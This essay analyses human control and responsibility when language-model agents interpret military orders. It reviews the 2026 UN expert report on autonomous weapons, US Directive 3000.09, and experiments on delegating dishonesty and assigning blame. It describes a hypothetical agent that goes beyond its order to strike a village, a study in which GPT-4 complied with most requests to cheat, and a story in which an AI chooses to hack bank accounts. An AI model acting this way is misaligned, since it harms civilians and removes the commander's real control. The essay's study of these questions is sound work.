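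### What the UN experts agreed

Governments have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and incendiary weapons. On 4 September 2026, their Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) adopted by consensus a report that contains elements for a possible future agreement.

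The report characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system partly by its ability to identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair explained on the last day that a system still counts if people give it only a category of targets and it picks the objects itself. Naming one particular enemy formation would be different. "Enemy vehicles using the north road" is a category, so agents of both designs would count.

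It is less clear whether the part that interprets the order belongs to the weapon. A language model might run on a computer at headquarters and pass targets to drones that carry only simple software. Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) examines such networks. Earlier drafts covered components that were "functionally integrated" with a weapon, which suggested that the weapon needed them to work. A missile battery can fire without data from a weather station, so the station would not have counted. A language model might not have counted either if the drones could fire without it. The adopted wording covers weapons and components "operating together". The chair thought the meaning had not changed, but Sari doubts it. If the model is now part of the weapon, states may have to give it the legal review that the First Additional Protocol requires for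 new weapons. A reviewer would then have good reason to ask how it interprets orders.

In the final week, the experts also changed their central phrase from "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". Israel supported the change because the old phrase could suggest that someone had to control the weapon continuously, whereas people can also exercise judgment when they design a system, set its limits, plan a mission or activate it. The United Kingdom argued that human mechanisms are only one kind of control, and that human judgment in applying the law is what matters. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement from the same week, urged states to put "human" before both nouns.

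The new phrase allows control by software, such as a lock that keeps drones on a road. This could work well for a literal agent, since a person can judge the rule before the software applies it. If the agent supplies its own purpose, that person has much less to judge. Davidovic goes further, concluding that some language-model agents make the required human judgment ineffective.

Some delegates wanted people to be able to act on their judgment throughout an operation. Singapore called this impossible for weapons such as air defences, which have only seconds to react. The objection does not apply to an order that takes all night to carry out, because a commander would have time to correct a misreading if the agent reported it.

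### When the agent interprets its own limits

The most relevant rule for an agent that interprets orders concerns changes to its mission. The December draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) asked states to ensure that a system cannot "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention. Human Rights Watch used stricter terms to describe the version the experts considered in September, saying it would ensure that only a human can change the target and mission parameters.

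A literal agent complies with this rule easily. The intent-inferring agent appears to break it, since it attacked a new kind of target in a new place. Its makers could argue that it changed nothing, because the commander's real parameter was his purpose, delaying the reinforcements, and closing the track fell within it. Before the report's adoption, Turkey stated for the record that the rule does not prevent autonomous functions within parameters that a human has already authorised. But whether the commander had authorised an attack on the track depends on what his order meant, which the two sides dispute.

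The rule therefore works well if a human has recorded the parameters as coordinates, object types and times. It gives much less protection if the parameters are written in ordinary language and the agent decides what they cover. The draft does not address this problem. It does not mention orders or the commander's intent, and it does not specify whether reading a parameter broadly counts as modifying it.

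Two details of the draft raise similar doubts. Its only example of a system modifying its parameters is real-time machine learning. The ban covers more than that, but the example may draw attention away from agents that change their targets without such learning. The note the agent stored at 2300 did not change the underlying model, but it still led the drones to the village. The draft also calls for states to review modifications that significantly affect how a weapon selects targets. An update to the language model could change how it interprets "stop", but an integrator might treat the update as routine maintenance and never send it for review.

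Earlier drafts required that a weapon's effects be predictable, traceable and explainable to the people responsible for using it. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objected in January that this wording had disappeared. According to the ICRC, the July draft restored similar requirements for how the weapons operate. These would be a natural basis for requiring an agent to show how it interpreted an order. But explaining a targeting decision is not quite the same as explaining how the order was interpreted. An agent can explain accurately why the track was a useful bypass without explaining why it thought anyone wanted bypasses closed.

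Under the December draft, nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine, and states and individuals remain responsible "for their decisions" about these weapons. At the September talks, Peru praised this principle, and Panama argued that human control is needed to determine who is legally responsible for a violation. The principle prevents the commander from blaming the agent, but it does not make him responsible for a decision to attack the village, because he never made one. It leaves open whether his decision to rely on the agent's interpretation is enough to make him responsible.

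On 21 November 2026 the treaty's members agreed in Geneva to begin developing international rules. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to draft them, and that states have not decided whether the rules will be binding. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) describes the decision as a path towards an agreement, while ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) emphasises the lack of firm commitment. Most states wanted a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia were reluctant.

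Two years would be enough to add a sentence on interpretation, if diplomats saw the need for one. Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human* (2025) suggests why they may not have seen it yet. The talks began long before large language models, and diplomats and AI researchers rarely share a vocabulary. The article points out that nobody can build a system that reflects human intent without understanding how people express it. Orders are one of the main ways people express intent in war.

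### The American directive and the commander's intentions

American officials have objected to the phrase "meaningful human control" for years. In a 2019 speech that Miller quotes, a member of the US delegation in Geneva argued that the phrase obscures the real issue, which is whether machines "help effectuate the intention of commanders and the operators of weapon systems". Taken alone, this sounds like an argument for intent inference, because an agent that spares the refugees carries out the commander's intention better than one that kills them.

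Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, is more cautious. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It requires designers to make sure that the people in charge of a weapon can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when it uses force. In a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, Oktenli presents this as current US policy but complains that it includes no mechanism to ensure that anyone exercises that judgment before a weapon acts.

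The 2012 version of the directive also required weapons to complete an engagement in a time frame "consistent with commander and operator intentions". The 2023 version extended this requirement to the geographic area and other operational constraints. A weapon that cannot comply must end the engagement or get further input from its operator. These provisions are close to the literal design because they treat an intention as a limit set by people and specify what the machine must do if it cannot stay within that limit.

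An agent that infers intent makes this boundary much harder to apply. It would check the strike on the village track against its own estimate of the commander's intentions, and the strike was consistent with that estimate. Officials could avoid this circularity by comparing the strike with what the commander actually wanted, but he had told nobody what he wanted on the north road. They would have to ask him afterwards, when he had a strong reason to deny ever wanting the track closed.

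The directive's rule on lost communications comes closer to addressing the problem. A semi-autonomous weapon, which attacks only targets that a human has selected, must not choose new ones when it loses contact with its operator. But the rule does not cover weapons that already select their own targets, such as the agents on the north road. The directive also does not require an agent to state how it understands an order before it acts.

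The verdicts below assume that the commander knew the agent's general capabilities but had received no read-back, and that only the agent's interpretation kept the drones on the road.

| Account or text | Literal execution: the passengers | Intent inference: the residents |
|---|---|---|
| Direct control of each use of force | Fails: nobody approved the strike | Fails for the same reason |
| Control of effects (Article 36, ICRC) | Mixed: stays within the limits on target, time and area, but nobody checked for civilians | Fails: the agent can leave the area and choose a new kind of target |
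| Tracking | Fails: it would have attacked whoever was in the trucks | Fails for the residents, although the same agent passes for the passengers |
| Tracing | Passes if one person knew both how the agent identifies trucks and who might be on the road | Doubtful: passes only if someone understood that it might attack places the order did not name |
| Control in the targeting process (Ekelhof) | Depends on whether staff studied the road before the order | Fails: no human step came between the inference and the strike |
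| Control through command (Miller) | Passes, though the commander used his control poorly | Fails, because he could not reliably limit where it operated |
| UN draft of December 2025 | Mostly passes on mission parameters; doubtful on anticipating effects | Unclear: the draft does not settle whether a broad reading modifies the mission |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Stays within the stated time and area | Unclear: the agent's own estimate of his intentions sets the boundary |

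## Whether people take responsibility for what they leave unsaid

The choice of machine may change what a commander puts in an order, though debates about human control mostly take the order as given and focus on what the machine does with it. A commander who knows that an agent will fill in whatever he omits has less reason to write it down. If he wants something done that he would be ashamed to ask for, he even has a reason to leave it out. His written order may look just like one that an honest officer kept short because he was in a hurry.

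Nobody seems to have tested this with officers and armed drones, but experiments with dice, electric shocks and imagined crimes test parts of it.

### Cheating through a machine

In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) used a standard test of honesty. Participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and reported each number, earning one US cent per point reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and someone who reported ten sixes earned 60.

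In the first experiment, 597 people in the United States either reported die rolls themselves or had to let a computer program report for them. One group gave the program explicit rules for what to report for each face of the die. Another group chose the program's training data from three sets of past reports: one honest, one sometimes inflated and one all sixes. The last group set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

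| How participants reported | What they had to specify | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| By themselves | Each number | About 95% |
| Through explicit rules | What to report for each face of the die | About 75% |
| Through training data | Which past reports to imitate | About 50% |
| Through a goal on a dial | How far to favour profit over accuracy | About 15% |

In a second experiment, with 801 people, those who had a program could choose whether to use it. About half used it, regardless of which kind they had, and their honesty rates were almost the same as in the first experiment.

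Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to people's dislike of seeing themselves as dishonest. Someone who turns the dial to maximum profit gets much the same lie as someone who writes a rule turning every roll of one into a six, but doesn't have to state it.

Writing explicit rules is fairly close to literal execution, since the program does only what the rules specify. The result somewhat supports the idea that having to spell things out makes people more careful. But honesty was still 20 percentage points lower among the rule writers than among people who reported for themselves, which the researchers had not expected. A quarter of the rule writers were willing to write down a lie for a machine to report.

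The dial is a looser match for intent inference because its program only raised the reported numbers until they reached a target, without inferring anything. The scoring may also make the dial look worse than the other interfaces, because only one of its seven settings counted as honest, and someone who chose a middle setting may have considered it a fair compromise. However, the main results held when the researchers relabelled the ends of the dial, and when they compared the reported numbers instead of counting how many people were honest.

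The dial resembles a good order under mission command in form, because it states what to achieve and leaves the method to the subordinate. An officer who gives such an order usually has nothing to hide. But this kind of order also suits an officer who has something to hide, and a reader may not be able to tell from the order alone which kind of officer wrote it.

### Orders in ordinary language

In a further experiment, Köbis and colleagues asked 390 people to write short instructions, in their own words, telling a human assistant and a chatbot how to report die rolls. The writers said that about 25% of their instructions asked for cheating. That is close to the rate for explicit rules and far below the rates for training data and the dial. The writers did not ask the chatbot to cheat significantly more often than they asked the human.

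Giving instructions in ordinary language therefore does not in itself seem to make people less honest. This may be because writing a sentence forces people to decide what to ask for, while the dial offered a ready-made setting. The participants had also watched short videos of how an agent would carry out honest and dishonest instructions, so they could hardly claim not to know what their words would do. A commander who has never seen how an agent interprets a vague order can more easily claim ignorance.

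How much the wording of a military order leaves open probably matters. English can express an exact rule, such as "report every roll as it falls", or something close to the dial, such as "get me as much as you can". A commander could tell an agent to stop army trucks on the north road unless they carry civilians, or to make sure nothing reaches the front by morning. If he privately accepts that the agent may hit the village, the second order lets him avoid mentioning it.

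The experiment cannot show how often officers would do this, but it suggests that designers should hesitate before giving commanders a slider between, say, "caution" and "results", because it would work like the dial in the experiment. Köbis and colleagues advise against any interface that makes it easier for people to claim they didn't know how a machine would interpret their instructions.

Readers may also see a request in an instruction that its writer doesn't admit to making. Outside raters judged that 40% of the instructions for the die-roll task asked for cheating. This was more than the writers admitted, mainly because the raters saw more requests to cheat a little. Either the writers understated what they wanted or the raters were too suspicious. Investigators reading a vague order after civilians have died would face the same uncertainty, as the courts-martial over My Lai did.

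The die-roll task has no obvious victim, so the researchers added a task in which cheating took money from a charity. Participants earned income, which a machine or a human assistant then reported for them, with a 35% tax going to the Red Cross. On average, the 695 people in the analysis intended machines to declare 83% of their income and human assistants to declare 85%, a small but statistically significant difference.

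People can also pick an agent that will do what they want without being told. When Köbis and colleagues let participants choose agents by their past reports, the participants preferred dishonest agents, and they chose fully dishonest machines more often than fully dishonest humans. Under the delegation argument, the commander is responsible for his decision to rely on an agent. An officer who picks an agent because it has a record of striking beyond its orders has therefore made a decision about the village, even if nothing is wrong with his written order.

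A human subordinate provides some protection because he may refuse. In the die-roll task in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, people obeyed 42% of instructions to cheat as much as possible, while OpenAI's GPT-4 obeyed 93%. Newer models have since replaced the models in the study and may behave differently.

### Ordering a shock

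Köbis and colleagues also asked participants how guilty and how responsible they felt, but found no clear pattern in the answers. Experiments with electric shocks measure these feelings more directly. In the 2018 study *Only giving orders?*, volunteers took turns ordering, giving and receiving painful shocks. The first experiment had 36 young women in groups of three. A commander and her agent each earned five euro cents for every shock the commander ordered.

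A tone followed each key press, and the women estimated the delay. A shorter estimate again counted as a sign of a stronger sense of agency, the feeling of having caused the result. On average, the women estimated 437 milliseconds when they chose to press the key themselves, 477 when they ordered someone else to press it, and 475 when they only watched another person choose. By this measure, they had no stronger sense of agency when giving the order than when watching.

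However, the women rated themselves 82% responsible as commanders and 89% responsible when they had acted freely, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers suspect that commanders reported what they knew they ought to feel. But the timing measure may have more to do with moving one's own hand than with responsibility, since the commanders spoke while the agents pressed a key.

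A second experiment, with 33 women, therefore gave commanders their own key. Their sense of agency was still no stronger when the agent had to obey than when she could ignore the order. In both experiments, the women knew they would play every role, which may have made them feel less responsible in each one.

In the second experiment, commanders rated themselves 90% responsible when the agent had to carry out their order, 64% when a computer might change the order at random, and 42% when the agent was free to disregard it. Commanders may therefore feel less responsible for an agent that interprets orders than for one that executes them literally. However, disregarding an order is not the same as interpreting it, and only the agents earned money from the shocks when they were free to choose.

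Giving orders to a machine that always obeys does not seem to weaken a person's sense of agency. In *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues (2022) had participants order either a person or a simple robot to press the shock button. In other rounds, participants were intermediaries who passed on the experimenter's orders to a person. Sense of agency did not differ between commanders and intermediaries, whether a person or a robot carried out the commander's order.

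Two limitations weaken this result. The researchers could use timing estimates from only 28 of the 48 participants, partly because many of the others had ordered almost no shocks or almost all the possible ones. Participants also never gave a shock directly, so the study cannot show whether their sense of agency was consistently weak or consistently strong.

When asked directly, participants said they felt most responsible when commanding the robot (86%), less when commanding a person (76%), and least as intermediaries (56%). A companion experiment with 38 people found almost no difference between commanding the robot (82%) and commanding a person (81%), so it is unclear whether commanding a robot increases the feeling of responsibility. But participants in both experiments seemed to feel that the robot had not reduced their responsibility. This fits the argument that a literal machine is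 only its commander's instrument, since the robot did exactly what they ordered.

Participants felt more responsible for the shocks when the robot carried them out than when a person did, yet in both cases they ordered between 22 and 23 shocks in 60 rounds on average. Across individuals, those who felt more responsible ordered fewer shocks, but this may be because people who order few shocks find it easier to accept responsibility for them.

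### Whom observers blame

A commander's feelings may affect how carefully he supervises an agent, but a court, a parliament or the victims' families will judge for themselves. The experiment that comes closest to comparing the two designs concerns a bank robbery by software. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked about 160 people in Britain and the United States to judge a user and an AI system on a scale from 0 to 100.

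When the user in the story told the AI to make money by hacking bank accounts, participants gave the user a blame score of 87 and the AI 47. When the user asked only for money and the AI decided to hack the accounts, the user's score fell to 50 and the AI's rose to 74. The scores barely changed in a third version, in which the AI set its own goal of gaining power and stole the money to achieve it.

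The experiment supports the conclusion that people blame a person less for a crime a machine chose than for one the person ordered. Participants also thought the outcome much less foreseeable for the user who had asked only for money. The experiment does not establish that a commander would receive similar leniency for leaving the method to his agent. Only the first user asked for a crime, and participants may have blamed that user for the criminal request rather than for specifying the method. The commander's order on the north road was lawful and identical under both designs.

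Participants also saw the user, but not the AI, as less of a cause of the harm when the story included the AI's developer. If people reason the same way about military agents, an inquiry that looks closely at the company behind the language model may lead them to hold the commander less responsible.

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) proposes that people assign responsibility within such a team by considering whether each member is free to act independently, and that they are aware of constraints on the AI's autonomy. This would explain why Carro and Lagnado's participants put most of the blame on the user who had specified everything. It would also suggest that people would blame a commander less if the agent had visibly interpreted the order for itself.

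Other work suggests that observers care more about what an agent did than about what kind of agent it is. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) presented 628 people with stories about driving, medicine and military decisions in which a human and a machine each acted independently. Participants blamed whichever one had violated a norm, and more blame for one meant less for the other. An observer who thinks the agent did wrong by attacking the village might therefore blame the commander less. But because the human and the machine in these stories acted independently, neither had to answer for how the other interpreted an order.

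*Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* asked 307 people about Sparrow's case of the surrendering soldiers, in which a general sends an aircraft to attack a metal factory and the pilot, human or AI, bombs the soldiers. The pilot does not misread the order, since no reading of it would support bombing them, so we can learn little from the answers about how people would assign blame for a misreading.

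*AI in the Sky* (Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, 2017) used a harder military case, in which a missile strike on a terrorist compound might kill a child and cancelling it might allow an attack. It compared how people judged a human drone pilot, an autonomous drone and an AI. Like the more recent studies, it did not compare an agent that executes an order literally with one that interprets it.

### From volunteers to commanders

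Most of these participants were students or people paid a little to answer online surveys. *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* (Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues, 2020) gives some idea of how soldiers differ. The study used a version of the shock task with 28 first-year cadets, 30 senior cadets who had trained for about five years and become lieutenants, and 27 privates from the Belgian armed forces.

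Like the civilian students tested earlier in the study, the lieutenants had a stronger sense of agency when they chose freely than when they obeyed. The first-year cadets and the privates showed no clear difference, apparently because their sense of agency was low even when they could choose. Students may therefore be better stand-ins for trained officers than for the soldiers below them. But all of these participants pressed the key themselves, so the study did not measure how officers feel when they give orders. It also compared different people at one time, so it is hard to be sure that officer training caused the difference between the groups.

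Soldiers and civilians may differ more when they defy an order. *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience* found that officer cadets who disobeyed had a lower sense of agency than civilians who did, even when they disobeyed to spare someone. This could matter for a junior officer ordered to close a road using an AI agent she does not trust.

The stakes differ even more. Cheating in the die-roll task could earn someone at most 25 cents. A commander may be risking a battle, his career or a prison sentence, which gives him more reason both to be careful with an order and to keep it vague. Vagueness can protect him in court, since a prosecutor has to prove what he intended or knew. But staff officers and lawyers may read his order before he sends it, and superiors may question him about it afterwards. It is plausible that some commanders would be tempted to abuse an agent that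 infers intent, and that the temptation would grow with how much an order lets them leave out. But the dial results don't justify predicting that 85% of commanders would abuse such an agent.

*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military decisions, notes that most earlier research used short encounters and dilemmas with only two options. Such tasks leave out many of the options a person has when writing an order, including exceptions, boundaries and instructions to call back.

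More importantly, the dice experiments test how people respond to temptation, while the commander on the north road may not have thought about the village. An officer who relies on an agent to fill gaps in orders could lose the habit of looking for them. That would be a failure of attention rather than honesty, and none of these experiments measures it.

### The missing experiment

In a direct test, serving officers would first write orders for an agent that guards a road in a simulation. Military participants have done similar tasks. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility*, cadets played drone operators who decided whether to attack, given the enemies present and the risk to bystanders.

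The researchers would tell half the officers that the agent does only what their words specify, and the other half that it works out what they want. They would then count how many officers stated a purpose, ruled out strikes on civilians or set a boundary, and record how long each officer spent on the order. Half of each group would earn a bonus for every enemy truck that failed to arrive, to help distinguish officers who were tempted to leave limits out from those who didn't think of them. With or without the bonus, each simulated civilian death would reduce a donation to the Red Cross. Before the agent started, all officers would privately record which actions they were willing to accept, so that they could not revise their intentions once they knew the outcome.

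Carro and Lagnado calculated that they needed 64 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a medium-sized difference between two groups. At that size, a study of two kinds of agent, each with and without a bonus, would need four groups, or 256 officers. Showing that the bonus affects one kind of agent more than the other would take more officers, which may be one reason nobody has run such a study.

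Observers would then judge a single strike on the north road. In every version, the commander would send the same lawful order, and the strike would destroy the same farm lorry and kill its driver. One group would read that a fixed definition of "enemy vehicle" covered the lorry. A second would read that the agent had inferred that the commander would want it stopped, and a third would read about a human lieutenant who drew the same inference. Each observer would separately rate how much the commander was to blame, whether he owed the driver's family an explanation, and whether he should be punished.

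The researchers could then remove the agent from the list of parties observers can hold responsible. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) does this with mock jurors, comparing how they divide fault when they can assign some of it to the AI and when they no longer can. If most of the agent's share went to the commander, it would suggest he risks becoming a moral crumple zone. If it went to nobody, observers would be recognising a responsibility gap. A final version would have the agent read its interpretation back to the commander before the strike, to test whether observers treat his silence as consent.
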